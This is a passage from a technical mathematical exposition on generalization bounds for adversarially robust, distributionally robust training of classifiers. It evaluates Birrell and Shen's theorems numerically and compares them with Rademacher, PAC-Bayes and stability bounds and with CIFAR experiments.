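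The exception is the hard ball, whose transformed loss is the same for every λ, so Duchi and Namkoong's theorems apply directly to the attacked losses. Up to a logarithmic factor, their bound on the excess robust risk falls like 1/√n for α ≥ 2 and like n^(−(α−1)/α) for α between 1 and 2, which is n^(−1/3) for α = 1.5. They also prove lower bounds showing that no method can achieve a better power of n for all data distributions. For KL, their general lower bound implies a rate slower than any power of n. These lower bounds are for the problem without transport, but adding a hard ball doesn't improve the rates, because a rare input with a high loss may be more than δ away from all the others.

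Their constants are large. For α = 2, r = 0.21, n = 50,000, losses between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, the bound on the error for a single fixed model is 2.2. The bound also contains the factor c/(c−1), which grows as the budget r shrinks. At r = 0.01, the bound is 26.

### Large multipliers

Birrell and Shen split the range of λ at a threshold λₙ, which the user of the theorem may choose, and treat the two parts separately. At large λ, both reweighting and leaving the δ-ball are expensive. A_P should then be close to E_P[L_θ^δ], the plain average of the hard-ball losses. Lemma 4.7 makes this precise:

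$$\big|A_P(\theta,\lambda)-E_P[L_\theta^\delta]\big|\le\lambda\psi^*(s/\lambda)+\beta\big[(f^*)'(f'(1)+\beta/\lambda)-1\big].$$

The first term is the difference between the transformed loss and the hard-ball loss, known from the proof without reweighting. The second limits what the adversary gains from reweighting. That gain cannot be negative, because the adversary can leave the weights alone. For an upper limit, set ν = −f′(1). Since f*(f′(1)) = f′(1), convexity gives, for every u ≥ 0,

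$$f^*(f'(1)+u)\le f'(1)+u\,(f^*)'(f'(1)+u).$$

Setting u = L_θ^λ/λ, which is at most β/λ, shows that A_P is at most the average transformed loss times (f*)′(f′(1) + β/λ). This factor tends to 1 as λ grows, because (f*)′(f′(1)) = 1. Losses are at most β, so the gain is at most β times the amount by which the factor exceeds 1.

For α = 2 the second term equals β²/λ, and for KL it equals β(e^(β/λ) − 1), which is nearly the same when λ is large. Both are about eight times larger than necessary, because the gain is at most β²/(8λ) in both cases. For α = 2 this follows from bounding the gain by the variance of the transformed losses divided by 2λ, and for KL it follows from Hoeffding's lemma.

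The same lemma holds for the sample, so for λ ≥ λₙ it remains to compare two averages of hard-ball losses, which is the problem already solved for a hard ball. The complexity term is

$$R_n=2\lambda_n\psi^*(s/\lambda_n)+2\beta\big[(f^*)'(f'(1)+\beta/\lambda_n)-1\big]+\frac{24}{\sqrt n}\int_0^\beta\sqrt{\log N(u)}\,du.$$

For KL with β = s = 1 and ψ(t) = t², the first two terms add up to about 2.5/λₙ. That is 0.011 at λₙ = √n ≈ 224 and 0.00025 at λₙ = 10,000.

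### Small multipliers

When λ is below λₙ, the proof has to keep ν in an interval that does not grow as λ shrinks. Lemma 4.5 does this, and it works because of how the adversary's weights depend on ν. In Birrell and Ebrahimi's formula, the adversary multiplies the original weight of a sample with scaled loss φ by (f*)′(φ − ν). Lowering ν raises these factors, and at the best ν they average 1.

Suppose a share p of the distribution has a scaled loss of at least a. If ν is low enough that (f*)′(a − ν) ≥ 1/p, these samples alone bring the average weight to at least 1, so ν need not go any lower. Now let b be the highest scaled loss. Once ν reaches b − f′(1), no weight exceeds 1, so ν need not go any higher.

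To apply the lemma, measure every loss downwards from the model's highest loss over all inputs and labels:

$$\Delta(z)=\sup_{\mathcal Z}L_\theta-L_\theta^\lambda(z)\ge0.$$

Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to A_P, so −Δ/λ can take the place of the scaled loss, and its upper limit is b = 0. Now take a label y for which the model's loss reaches its overall peak. The adversary can move any sample with this label to the peak, or as near to it as desired, at a cost of at most M. Therefore Δ(z) ≤ λM for these samples, and

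$$-\Delta(z)/\lambda\ge-M,$$

however small λ is. The division by λ has cancelled out. Birrell and Shen print an upper limit on −Δ at this point, where the argument needs the lower limit −λM, but their next step uses the correct one.

Let p₀ be a number below the share of the rarest class, and choose ν̃ so that

$$(f^*)'(-M-\tilde\nu)\ge1/p_0.$$

The best ν then lies between ν̃ and −f′(1) for every model and every λ. With M = 1 and p₀ = 0.09, the interval runs from −4.4 to −1 for KL and from −12.1 to −1 for α = 2. With β = 1, Birrell's older lemma gives an interval from −11 to −1 at λ = 0.1 and from −101 to −1 at λ = 0.01.

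Because ν cannot fall below ν̃, no weight can exceed

$$w_{\max}=(f^*)'(-\tilde\nu).$$

The adversary can therefore multiply a sample's original weight by at most w_max. This limit is at least 1/p₀, the factor needed to put all the weight on a class with share p₀.

For fixed λ and ν, the objective is again an average over samples. The functions to average are

$$g_{\theta,\lambda,\nu}=\lambda\big[f^*(-\nu)-f^*(-\Delta/\lambda-\nu)\big].$$

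They lie between 0 and βw_max, so McDiarmid's inequality applies with βw_max in place of β. A finite cover now needs a grid for λ and another for ν, besides the cover of the original losses. Three limits determine how fine they must be:

- Changing the model changes g by at most w_max times the largest change in the loss.
- Changing ν by one unit changes g by at most 2λₙw_max.
- Changing λ by one unit changes g by at most H, where

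$$H=f^*(-\tilde\nu)-\inf f^*+\sup_{t\ge\tilde\nu}\big|t\,(f^*)'(-t)\big|+w_{\max}\big(\max\{-f'(1),-\tilde\nu\}+M\big).$$

H can be finite even though the derivative of g with respect to λ contains Δ/λ, because that term is multiplied by the sample's weight, which is almost zero when Δ/λ is very large. For KL, the product behaves like ve^(−v), which stays bounded as v grows. With M = 1 and p₀ = 0.09, H is about 330 for KL and 380 for α = 2.

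Dudley's integral then gives

$$\tilde R_n=\frac{24}{\sqrt n}\int_0^{\beta w_{\max}}\sqrt{\log\left[\left\lceil\frac{\lambda_nH}{2h_1(u)}\right\rceil\left\lceil\frac{(-f'(1)-\tilde\nu)\lambda_nw_{\max}}{h_2(u)}\right\rceil N\!\left(\frac{h_3(u)}{w_{\max}}\right)\right]}\,du,$$

where h₁, h₂ and h₃ divide the accuracy u between λ, ν and the model.

### Every class must appear often enough

Every class has a share above p₀ in the population by definition, but a class could by chance be scarce or missing in the sample. If some model's loss peaks in that class, the limit on ν may fail for that model. Because the class in which each model's loss peaks is not known in advance, the proof requires every class to have a share of at least p₀ in the sample.

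The chance that a class with population share p_y falls below p₀ in the sample is at most exp(−2n(p_y − p₀)²). Summing these bounds over all classes gives a bound that holds for every model. With ten equally common classes, n = 50,000 and p₀ = 0.09, the sum is 10e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.0005. Raising p₀ toward the true share of 0.1 makes w_max slightly smaller but quickly increases the sum. At p₀ = 0.095 it is 0.82, which is too large for a useful guarantee. With 1,000 samples, keeping the sum at 0.01 requires lowering p₀ to 0.041.

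### The two theorems

Combining both ranges of λ gives Theorem 4.3 of Birrell and Shen. For every n, ε > 0, r > 0 and λₙ > 0,

$$P^n\Big(\pm\big(\inf_\theta F_r(\theta)-\inf_\theta F_{n,r}(\theta)\big)\ge\max\{R_n,\tilde R_n\}+\varepsilon\Big)$$
$$\le\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{\beta^2}\Big)+\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{(\beta w_{\max})^2}\Big)+\sum_y e^{-2n(p_y-p_0)^2}.$$

The first exponential covers λ ≥ λₙ, the second covers λ < λₙ, and the sum covers samples in which some class is too rare. As in the case without reweighting, the budget r does not appear in the bound.

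Theorem 4.9 concerns the trained model θₙ. If training comes within ε_opt of the lowest robust training loss, except with probability p_opt, then

$$P^n\Big(F_r(\theta_n)\ge\inf_\theta F_r(\theta)+2\max\{R_n,\tilde R_n\}+\varepsilon_{\rm opt}+\varepsilon\Big)$$
$$\le p_{\rm opt}+2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2\beta^2}\Big)+2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2(\beta w_{\max})^2}\Big)+2\sum_y e^{-2n(p_y-p_0)^2}.$$

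The proof splits the excess risk as before and allows ε/2 for each of the two sampling errors, which explains the smaller exponents.

One can again halve the complexity term, because the empirical optimum does not tend to exceed the population optimum. Lee and colleagues point out a similar effect for certainty equivalents, which tend to underestimate their population values when computed on a sample, because the minimization over ν adapts to the sample. Bounding how far the empirical optimum can exceed the population optimum does not need the condition on the classes either.

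The rates depend on λₙ. Suppose ψ*(v) shrinks at least as fast as v^(q/(q−1)) near zero, as it does for a power penalty with exponent q. Birrell and Shen set λₙ proportional to n raised to the larger of (q−1)/2 and ½, so for a quadratic penalty λₙ grows like √n. If the entropy integrals are finite, R_n is then of order 1/√n and R̃_n is of order √(log n / n). The logarithm in R̃_n comes from the grids for λ and ν, which need more points as λₙ grows.

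For a fixed budget r, setting λₙ = β/r removes the logarithm. Multipliers above β/r can again be ignored, so the bound no longer requires R_n. The bound is then of order 1/√n, and the losses need not be Lipschitz, but it again depends on the budget, though only through √log(1/r).

### What reweighting costs

The constant w_max multiplies the deviation term, and it multiplies the complexity term too, because the substitution u = w_max·v turns the integral in R̃_n into w_max times an integral from 0 to β. At the largest permitted ν̃, which gives the smallest constant,

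$$w_{\max}=\frac{e^M}{p_0}\ \text{ for KL},\qquad w_{\max}=\Big((\alpha-1)M+p_0^{-(\alpha-1)}\Big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}\ \text{ for an }\alpha\text{-divergence}.$$

For α = 2, the second formula is M + 1/p₀. The table gives the values of these formulas for ten equally common classes, p₀ = 0.09, β = 1 and n = 50,000. The deviation terms use one-sided 95% confidence.

| Divergence | w_max, M = 1 | Deviation term, M = 1 | w_max, M = 100 | Deviation term, M = 100 |
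|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (samples only moved) | – | 0.0055 | – | 0.0055 |
| α = 3 | 11 | 0.06 | 18 | 0.10 |
| α = 2 | 12 | 0.07 | 111 | 0.61 |
| α = 1.5 | 15 | 0.08 | 2,844 | 16 |
| KL | 30 | 0.17 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 2 × 10⁴² |

Even at M = 1, bringing the deviation term back to 0.0055 would take about 7 million samples for α = 2 and 46 million for KL. For the excess risk in Theorem 4.9, the deviation term at M = 1 is 0.15 for α = 2 and 0.37 for KL, compared with 0.011 when samples are only moved.

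Reweighting worsens the complexity term at least as much. For the one-parameter losses θx, with inputs and slopes between 0 and 1, the bound under a hard ball without reweighting has a complexity term of 0.058. With reweighting and M = 1, R̃_n is at least 0.7 for α = 2 and 1.8 for KL, before counting the grids for λ and ν. No loss exceeds 1, so the KL bound is vacuous for a class with a single parameter and 50,000 samples.

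M = 100 is not an extreme value. Take inputs between 0 and 1, δ = 0.1 and a quadratic penalty. With M = 1 and the budget of 0.21 from the three-sample example, the adversary can move every input 0.41 beyond the ball, more than four times δ. With M = 100 it can move every input only 0.04 beyond the ball, which is closer to the small excess a soft ball is meant to allow. At this M, the KL bound would need about 10⁹¹ samples to reduce its deviation term to 0.1.

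When samples are only moved, M appears inside a logarithm, and doubling both the transport cost and the budget changes nothing. With reweighting, the transport cost is added to an f-divergence, so its scale matters. M then enters the constant linearly for α = 2 and exponentially for KL. Scaling down the transport cost would improve the bound but also let the adversary move inputs farther.

The bound's exponential growth partly reflects growth in the actual gap between the population and sample robust losses. In the earlier example, one input in 50,000 is at 1. If the transport cost is M times the squared distance and the sample misses the input at 1, the gap is 0.00003 at M = 1, 0.0006 at M = 5, 0.007 at M = 10 and 0.016 at M = 100. As M increases, the problem approaches pure reweighting, for which the gap is 0.017, so the actual gap levels off while the bound keeps growing.

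A lower limit on the multiplier λ would help. If the best λ were at least 0.25 for every model, on both the population and the sample, Birrell's older lemma would replace w_max by e⁴ ≈ 55 for KL, whatever M is. With M = 100, the older constant is smaller than w_max for every λ above about 0.01. But a general lower limit may not exist, because the best λ can approach zero when the budget is large enough to bring every sample to the highest loss.

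### Where the theorems apply

The proof applies only to classification because it needs many samples with the same label as the model's worst point. If labels are continuous, as in regression, every label may have probability zero, which would make p₀ zero and w_max infinite.

The transport cost must be finite between any two inputs with the same label, because the adversary must be able to move any sample of a class to that class's worst point. This excludes hard balls and soft balls whose penalty becomes infinite beyond some distance. M therefore can't be lowered by cutting off a steep penalty, although it can be when samples are only moved. The inputs must also be bounded, as they must for soft balls in the proof without reweighting.

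KL and all α-divergences with α > 1 satisfy the conditions on f and allow both very large and zero weights. The KL divergence with its arguments reversed does not satisfy the conditions, because it is infinite whenever a sample has zero weight.

**Rare classes.** A class with a 1% share forces p₀ below 0.01 even if the other classes are common. With n = 50,000 and an allowed failure probability of 0.0005 for this class, the theorem's formula requires p₀ ≈ 0.0013. At M = 1, w_max is then about 2,100 for KL and 780 for α = 2. Much of the size of these values comes from McDiarmid's inequality, which ignores that the count of a rare class varies little. The multiplicative Chernoff bound, which is standard for such counts, allows p₀ ≈ 0.0083 at the same failure probability and lowers w_max to about 330 for KL and 120 for α = 2.

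Class frequencies would not matter if each model's loss had the same peak in every class. Every sample, whatever its label, could then reach the overall peak at a transport cost of at most M, so p₀ could be arbitrarily close to 1. At M = 1, the constants would fall to about 2.7 for KL and 2 for α = 2. A loss capped at β has this property if, for each model and each class, some input reaches the cap. A model that ignores its input and always favours one class may not meet this condition.

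## Putting numbers in and checking the assumptions

When samples are only moved, the trained model's excess robust risk is at most 4D_n + ε_opt + ε, with the stated probability. A typical run of adversarial training on images, with a hard ball of δ = 8/255 and cross-entropy loss, does not meet the theorem's conditions, but most of the violations are easy to fix.

### Is the loss bounded?

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so it has no upper limit. If the inputs and weights are bounded, the loss is bounded too, but the bound can be large. With ten classes whose scores differ by at most 20, the bound is about 22, and the deviation term grows in proportion to it.

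One repair is to clip the loss at some value β. Under a hard ball this leaves the attack unchanged, because clipping the highest loss in the ball gives the highest clipped loss. But samples above the cap no longer produce a gradient. Another repair is to mix the model's probabilities with a small uniform share. With ten classes and a 1% share, the correct class has a probability of at least 0.001, so the loss is at most 6.9. At n = 50,000 and 95% confidence, the deviation term for the excess risk is then 0.076, compared with 0.011 for a loss between 0 and 1.

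People usually report robust accuracy, but the error on each example jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so its slope there is not finite. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) uses the ramp loss instead. This loss depends on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. It is 0 for margins of at least γ and rises linearly to 1 as the margin falls to zero. The ramp loss is never below the error, so an upper bound on the robust ramp loss also bounds the robust error rate.

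### How steep is the loss?

The slope s_Θ in the parameters always affects the size of the bound, while the slope s in the input affects it only under a soft ball.

For a fully connected ReLU network, s is at most the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output times the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The slope with respect to one layer's weights is at most the length of the attacked input times the norms of all the other layers. An image of 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a length of 55, so if three other layers have norms of 10 each, the slope can reach 55,000. A slope of 55,000 instead of 1 makes the entropy integral only 2.6 times as large, but the closed formula 235 times as large. The formulas for D_n assume that the parameters form a ball of radius 1, so for a larger ball the slope is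 also multiplied by the radius.

Measuring gradients at many inputs gives only a lower limit on the maximum slope. To enforce an upper one, the trainer can cap each layer's norm and scale the layer back whenever an update exceeds the cap. The caps have to be fixed before training. Reading the norms off the trained network instead means choosing the class of models after seeing the data, which requires a correction for the number of classes that could have been chosen. With 19 layers and about 700 candidate caps for each, from 1 to 1,000 in steps of 1%, this correction raises the one-sided deviation term from 0.0055 to 0.036.

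A single slope can also be too pessimistic. Modern networks often rescale a vector x inside a layer by dividing it by √(|x|²/d + c), where |x| is the length of x, d is its number of coordinates and c is a small constant. For c = 0.00001, the steepest slope is 316. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces the straight line st with a concave function that limits how much the output can change after a move of length t. For d = 512 and a move of 1, this limit is 45, compared with 316 for the straight line. Birrell and Shen's proof would still work with such a function for the loss in place of st, as long as the function goes to zero as t does and the inputs are bounded.

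### Are the samples independent?

Random crops of the same photograph are not independent samples, so if a trainer turns 50,000 photographs into 500,000 crops, n is still 50,000. We can apply the bound by treating the average attacked loss over a photograph's crops as that photograph's loss. The bound holds unchanged because these averages are independent, they lie in the same range, and averaging cannot increase the distance between two loss functions. It then applies to the population of cropped photographs.

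Synthetic images change the population more. Suppose a trainer adds 950,000 images from a generator to 50,000 real ones. If the generator learned from separate data, the samples are independent, but the guarantee covers a population that is 95% generated images. For a loss between 0 and 1, a model's robust losses on real and generated images can differ by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, and drawing more synthetic images does not reduce that distance. If the generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs, the combined sample is not independent, and the theorem applies to the synthetic images alone, with the generator held fixed.

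### What was tuned on the training data?

The budget r may be chosen after looking at the results, and, as shown earlier, correcting for a choice among ten values of δ loosens the bound very little. The same correction covers other choices. Picking the best of 100 architectures on the training data raises the one-sided deviation term from 0.0055 to 0.0087, and the complexity term must be that of the largest class.

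The bound still holds when training stops early, because it holds for every model in the class. Stopping early raises ε_opt, however, since training ends before reaching the lowest robust training loss. This weakens the guarantee, even when stopping early improves the model.

### The error of the attack

As noted earlier, ε_opt refers to the exact robust training loss. Write A_n(θ) for the loss that the attack finds. It is never above F_{n,r}(θ), since any input the attack finds is one the adversary could have chosen. Hence the minimum of A_n over all models is no higher than the minimum of F_{n,r}, and

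$$\varepsilon_{\rm opt}\le\underbrace{A_n(\theta_n)-\inf_\theta A_n(\theta)}_{\text{error of the training}}+\underbrace{F_{n,r}(\theta_n)-A_n(\theta_n)}_{\text{error of the attack}}.$$

Only the attack's error on the trained model matters, but training tends to select models on which that error is large. Suppose the attack finds the exact robust loss of 0.5 for one model, but finds a loss of only 0.4 for another whose exact robust loss is 0.9. Training therefore selects the second model, and the optimization error is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 even though the training loss has reached its minimum. Running a longer attack afterwards may reveal the problem, but it also gives only a lower bound on the exact loss.

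A certificate provides an upper bound U_n(θ) ≥ F_{n,r}(θ). If the attack finds 0.30 and the certificate gives 0.45, the attack's error is at most 0.15. Because losses are never negative, the total optimization error ε_opt is also at most 0.45, regardless of how well the optimizer worked.

The simplest certificate adds sδ to the loss on the unaltered input. At δ = 8/255, it is useless for a loss between 0 and 1 once s exceeds 32, which a product of layer norms easily does. Tighter certificates replace the attacker's problem with a larger one that a computer can solve exactly. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues use a semidefinite relaxation, which optimizes over matrices instead of inputs. They prove that the population's robust error rate is at most the share of training samples with a certified margin of γ or less, plus a complexity term and a deviation term, all of which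 can be computed.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) object in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* that bounds on such substitute losses may not give meaningful bounds on the original one. The objection is strongest for substitutes that can be lower than the true loss, such as the loss after a single gradient step. A certified substitute is an upper bound on the loss under attack, but it doesn't bound the excess risk against the real attacker, because the relaxation may be unable to certify the best model in the class.

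### Two sample sizes

For the hard ball, with a loss between 0 and 1 and a parameter slope of 1, the closed formula gives 4D_n ≤ 96√(2k/n), where k is the number of parameters. A complexity term of 0.1 therefore requires about 1.8 million samples per parameter. Evaluating the entropy integral numerically reduces this to 0.42 million. Using the smaller term 2D_n, which is enough for the excess risk, further reduces it to 0.105 million.

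| | Linear classifier, 10 parameters | Network, 1 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Samples for 4D_n = 0.1, closed formula | 18 million | 1.8 trillion |
| Samples for 4D_n = 0.1, integral | 4.2 million | 420 billion |
| Samples for 2D_n = 0.1, integral | 1.05 million | 105 billion |
| 4D_n at n = 50,000, integral | 0.92 | 290 |
| 2D_n at n = 50,000, integral | 0.46 | 145 |

For the linear classifier with 50,000 samples, the original bound is just below 1, and the improved bound is still weak. For the network, the bound is vacuous because it is no lower than 1, and the excess risk is already at most 1 when the loss cannot exceed 1.

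The bound is large because of the covering number. Each parameter counts as a separate direction in which the model could fit noise, so the logarithm of the covering number grows in proportion to k. Better constants would not help, because √(k/n) is already 4.5 for the network. The deviation term is only 0.011. The complexity term is the same for ordinary training, so the adversary does not cause the problem, though reweighting would multiply that term by w_max.

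### Only the trained model has to generalize

The proof of the excess-risk bound suggests where a better measure of complexity could go. Comparing the two optimal values in the direction it needs takes only the deviation term, as shown earlier, so with high probability

$$F_r(\theta_n)-\inf_\theta F_r(\theta)\le\big[F_r(\theta_n)-F_{n,r}(\theta_n)\big]+\varepsilon_{\rm opt}+\varepsilon.$$

The bracketed term is the trained model's generalization gap. Birrell and Shen bound it by the largest gap of any model in the class, but any other valid bound also works.

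The most direct replacement is a measurement on held-out data. With 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, a hard ball and a loss between 0 and 1, the excess risk is, with 95% confidence, at most the measured gap between test and training robust loss plus ε_opt plus 0.020. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, trained the 19-layer network VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and measured robust error rates of 0.02% on the training images and 58.92% on the test images. If their attack found the worst perturbation of every image, the excess robust error is at most 0.61.

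This result is weak because it leaves open whether some other network in the class has a robust error close to zero. It is still far below 290 and does not depend on the number of parameters, but we cannot use it to predict before training how many samples will be enough.

### Adversarial Rademacher complexity

Adversarial Rademacher complexity is the Rademacher complexity of the attacked losses. Bounding it directly would replace the covering number and the entropy integral in the proof and leave symmetrization and McDiarmid's inequality unchanged. For linear classifiers, this gives a much tighter bound.

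If the loss falls as the margin rises, the best attack on a linear classifier with weights w lowers every sample's margin by δ times a norm of w. The amount is the same for all samples, so the only noise it can help to fit is the average of the random signs, which is typically no larger than 1/√n. Awasthi and colleagues turn this into a bound for every pair of norms. If the weights have an a-norm of at most W, and the attacker's limit δ applies to the b-norm of the change in the input, then

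$$\mathcal R_n(\text{attacked})\le\mathcal R_n(\text{ordinary})+\frac{\delta W}{2\sqrt n}\max\{d^{\,1-1/a-1/b},\,1\},$$

where d is the number of input coordinates. (The a-norm is the a-th root of the sum of the coordinates' a-th powers, and the ∞-norm is the largest coordinate, both in absolute value.) The complexity is also at least the larger of the ordinary complexity and the added term divided by √2, so the bound is right up to a constant.

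If the ten-parameter classifier has weights of length at most 1, inputs of length at most 0.9, and attacks of length at most 0.1, its slope in the parameters is at most 1, as in the table. Twice the complexity is then at most 1.9/√n. At n = 50,000 this bound is 0.0085, compared with 0.46 from the covering number. The bound falls to 0.1 at about 360 samples, regardless of the number of parameters.

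The norms have to suit the attack. When the attacker may change every pixel by δ, b is infinite. Limiting the length of the weight vector (a = 2) then gives the added term a factor of √d, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, whereas limiting the sum of the absolute weights (a = 1) gives a factor of 1. Yin and colleagues had already proved this for pixel attacks and tested it on linear classifiers with 1,000 MNIST images, where penalizing the sum of absolute weights reduced the generalization gap under attack. They also proved that the factor √d remains for neural networks if one limits only the product of the layers' norms.

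Deep networks are harder because the standard proofs go through a network layer by layer, with the inputs to each layer held fixed. Under attack, the worst input depends on all the layers at once. Xiao and colleagues get around this by comparing two attacked networks at one well-chosen point in the ball, where the unattacked networks differ at least as much. They can then cover the weights themselves, and for attacks limited in length they obtain

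$$\mathcal R_n(\text{attacked})\le\frac{24\,(B+\delta)}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{k\log(3l)}\;\prod_{j=1}^{l}M_j$$

for binary classification with a loss of slope 1, where B is the length of the longest training input, l the number of layers, k the number of weights and M_j the limit on the root of the sum of squared weights in layer j.

This bound still contains the factor √k. For a million weights in five layers, with B + δ and the product of the norms both equal to 1, it is 177 at n = 50,000, while the corresponding D_n is 73. The bound is therefore no improvement for large networks, and it multiplies the complexity by the product of the norms, which is usually huge. Xiao and colleagues report that the bounds exceed 10⁹ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10. For a loss between 0 and 1, 20 million parameters and a slope of a billion, the entropy integral gives about 1,100, which is also vacuous but nearly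 a million times smaller.

Their lower bound contains the product of the norms without the factors for width and depth, so those factors may be artefacts of the proof. The norms do seem to matter in practice. Across 88 trained VGG networks, adversarial training consistently led to a larger product of norms, relative to the margin, than ordinary training. On unaltered images, the adversarially trained VGG-19 had a generalization gap of 26%, compared with 10% after ordinary training. This correlation does not establish that larger norms cause the larger gap. Stronger weight decay narrowed the gap but made the networks fit the training data less well.

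Chu's bound on the gap doesn't depend on width or depth. It is the most that any model's loss can rise when the data move by the Wasserstein distance between sample and population. Chu compares this with a conventional complexity term, which is about 365 for a network the size of GPT-3 and a billion samples. But the argument requires a ball that contains the population, which brings back the curse of dimensionality. For d = 12,288 and a billion samples, the factor n^(−1/d) is 0.998.

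Chu also proves that an attack raises the Rademacher complexity of a class by at most the largest average rise in the training loss, and hence by at most sδ. Chu says that for networks this term also shrinks at the rate n^(−1/d). But the δ in this term is the attacker's budget, which stays fixed as n grows, so for networks the term does not shrink with n.

### PAC-Bayes and stability

A PAC-Bayes bound covers a random model instead of every model in a class. The trainer fixes a distribution over weights before seeing the data, called the prior, and after training reports a second distribution, for instance the trained weights plus random noise. For error rates, *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) gives the bound on the average gap under attack as

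$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\,\big(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(2n/\eta)\big)}{n-1}}$$

with probability at least 1 − η, where KL is the divergence of the second distribution from the prior. It replaces the whole chain from covering number to McDiarmid's inequality.

A gap of 0.1 at n = 50,000 and 95% confidence requires a KL divergence of at most 48. Suppose both distributions are Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, and the network has a million weights. The random noise must then be about 100 times as long as the change training made to the weights, and the noisy network must still classify well under attack. Putting more of the noise in the directions that matter least would relax this requirement.

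To extend the result from a noisy network to the trained one, the proof requires a margin γ large enough that the noise cannot change the prediction. The resulting bound again contains the product of the layers' norms. With ten layers that can each double the length of a vector, that product alone is 1,024. This version of the bound no longer has an extra term specific to the attack method. *S2O* (2026) uses it to motivate a training method based on the second-order statistics of the weights.

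In linear regression, the worst attack has a closed form. For this setting, *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives PAC-Bayes bounds on the ordinary and the attacked loss, each with an ordinary and a robust posterior. The bounds followed the measured behaviour in its experiments. In *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021) obtain tight bounds for majority votes of many models by averaging the risk over perturbations. This is a weaker requirement than the worst case, so their bounds do not limit the loss in the minimax problem. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) applies a PAC-Bayes bound at successive stages of adversarial training. A bound for the whole class cannot distinguish these stages.

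Stability arguments bound the generalization gap using the training algorithm, so the bound holds whatever the size of the class. If replacing one training sample changes the trained model's attacked loss at any input by at most e, the expected generalization gap is at most e. Proving that e is small is difficult. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) bounds e for convex losses when several connected agents train together. The bound grows with the strength of the attack and the number of training steps, as it does for a single agent, and experiments with logistic regression agreed with it. The result does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Longer training also lowers the optimization error ε_opt but loosens the stability bound, so stopping early may give the smallest total.

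## Comparing the bounds with trained models

Birrell and Shen report no experiments. They motivate the soft ball and reweighting by citing two earlier studies, one by Bui and colleagues and a later one by Birrell and Ebrahimi, which found that these changes made image classifiers harder to attack. Both studies measured accuracy under attack, whereas the theorems bound excess robust risk.

Bui and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images but 100 classes. They used three losses (PGD training, TRADES and MART), each with a hard ball and with their soft version. The training attack took 10 steps, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. Birrell and Ebrahimi used the same network, data and attack sizes and added reweighting.

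The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that is usually stronger than PGD alone.

| Data and loss | Hard ball | Soft ball | With reweighting | Ball used with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 42.5 | 44.8 (48.4 when rerun) | 48.6 | Soft |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 49.1 | 49.9 | 51.8 | Hard |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 48.2 | 49.1 | 50.6 | Hard |
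| CIFAR-100, PGD | 39.3 | 41.9 | 43.8 | Soft |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 46.7 | 47.8 | 49.9 | Hard |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 44.8 | 48.5 | 50.2 | Hard |

### How much the soft ball adds

The soft ball improved accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 points. However, Bui and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 test images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The difference between two networks tested on the same images has a smaller standard error, 1.0 point if exactly one of the two is right on 10% of the images. The three smallest gains could therefore be due to the choice of test images.

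Bui and colleagues also tested a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The soft ball added 0.9 points to PGD training, 0.6 to TRADES and 0.5 to AWP, a method that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs. Assuming the same 10% disagreement, the standard error of each gain is 0.3 points. The soft ball probably helps, but by less than the ResNet18 results suggest. Bui and colleagues' highest score was 54.5%, and they note that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, listed 56.2% for a network of this kind trained with AWP combined with TRADES.

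A soft-ball adversary moves pixels slightly farther than a hard-ball adversary with the same δ, but the larger distance alone doesn't explain why soft-ball training gives higher accuracy under attack. Bui and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD and tested them against a PGD attack of 8/255. Networks trained with hard balls of radius 0.031, 0.034 and 0.037 reached 46.0%, 46.7% and 44.9% accuracy, while the network trained with a soft ball with δ = 0.031 reached 48.9%.

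The hard ball and the soft ball differ most under attacks stronger than those used in training. On MNIST, with training at δ = 0.3 and an attack of 0.375, accuracy was 6.8% for the hard ball and 79.2% for the soft ball. This matters if the attacker's strength is uncertain, but a bound on the excess risk against the training adversary does not cover an attacker with a larger δ.

The budget r may also have had little influence on some of these models. In a small experiment on synthetic data, Bui and colleagues found that the multiplier λ converged to zero whatever its starting value. Their update lowers λ when the adversary uses less than its full budget, so this adversary was probably not using all of it. If so, a slightly larger budget would have changed nothing.

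### Separating reweighting from the soft ball

Birrell and Ebrahimi's abstract reports gains of 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack. These are the differences between TRADES with a hard ball and reweighting and TRADES with a soft ball and no reweighting, so both the ball and the reweighting change. When both models use the hard ball, reweighting adds 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100 to TRADES, and 2.4 and 5.4 points to MART. Birrell and Ebrahimi compared soft-ball training with and without reweighting only for PGD, where reweighting adds 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100.

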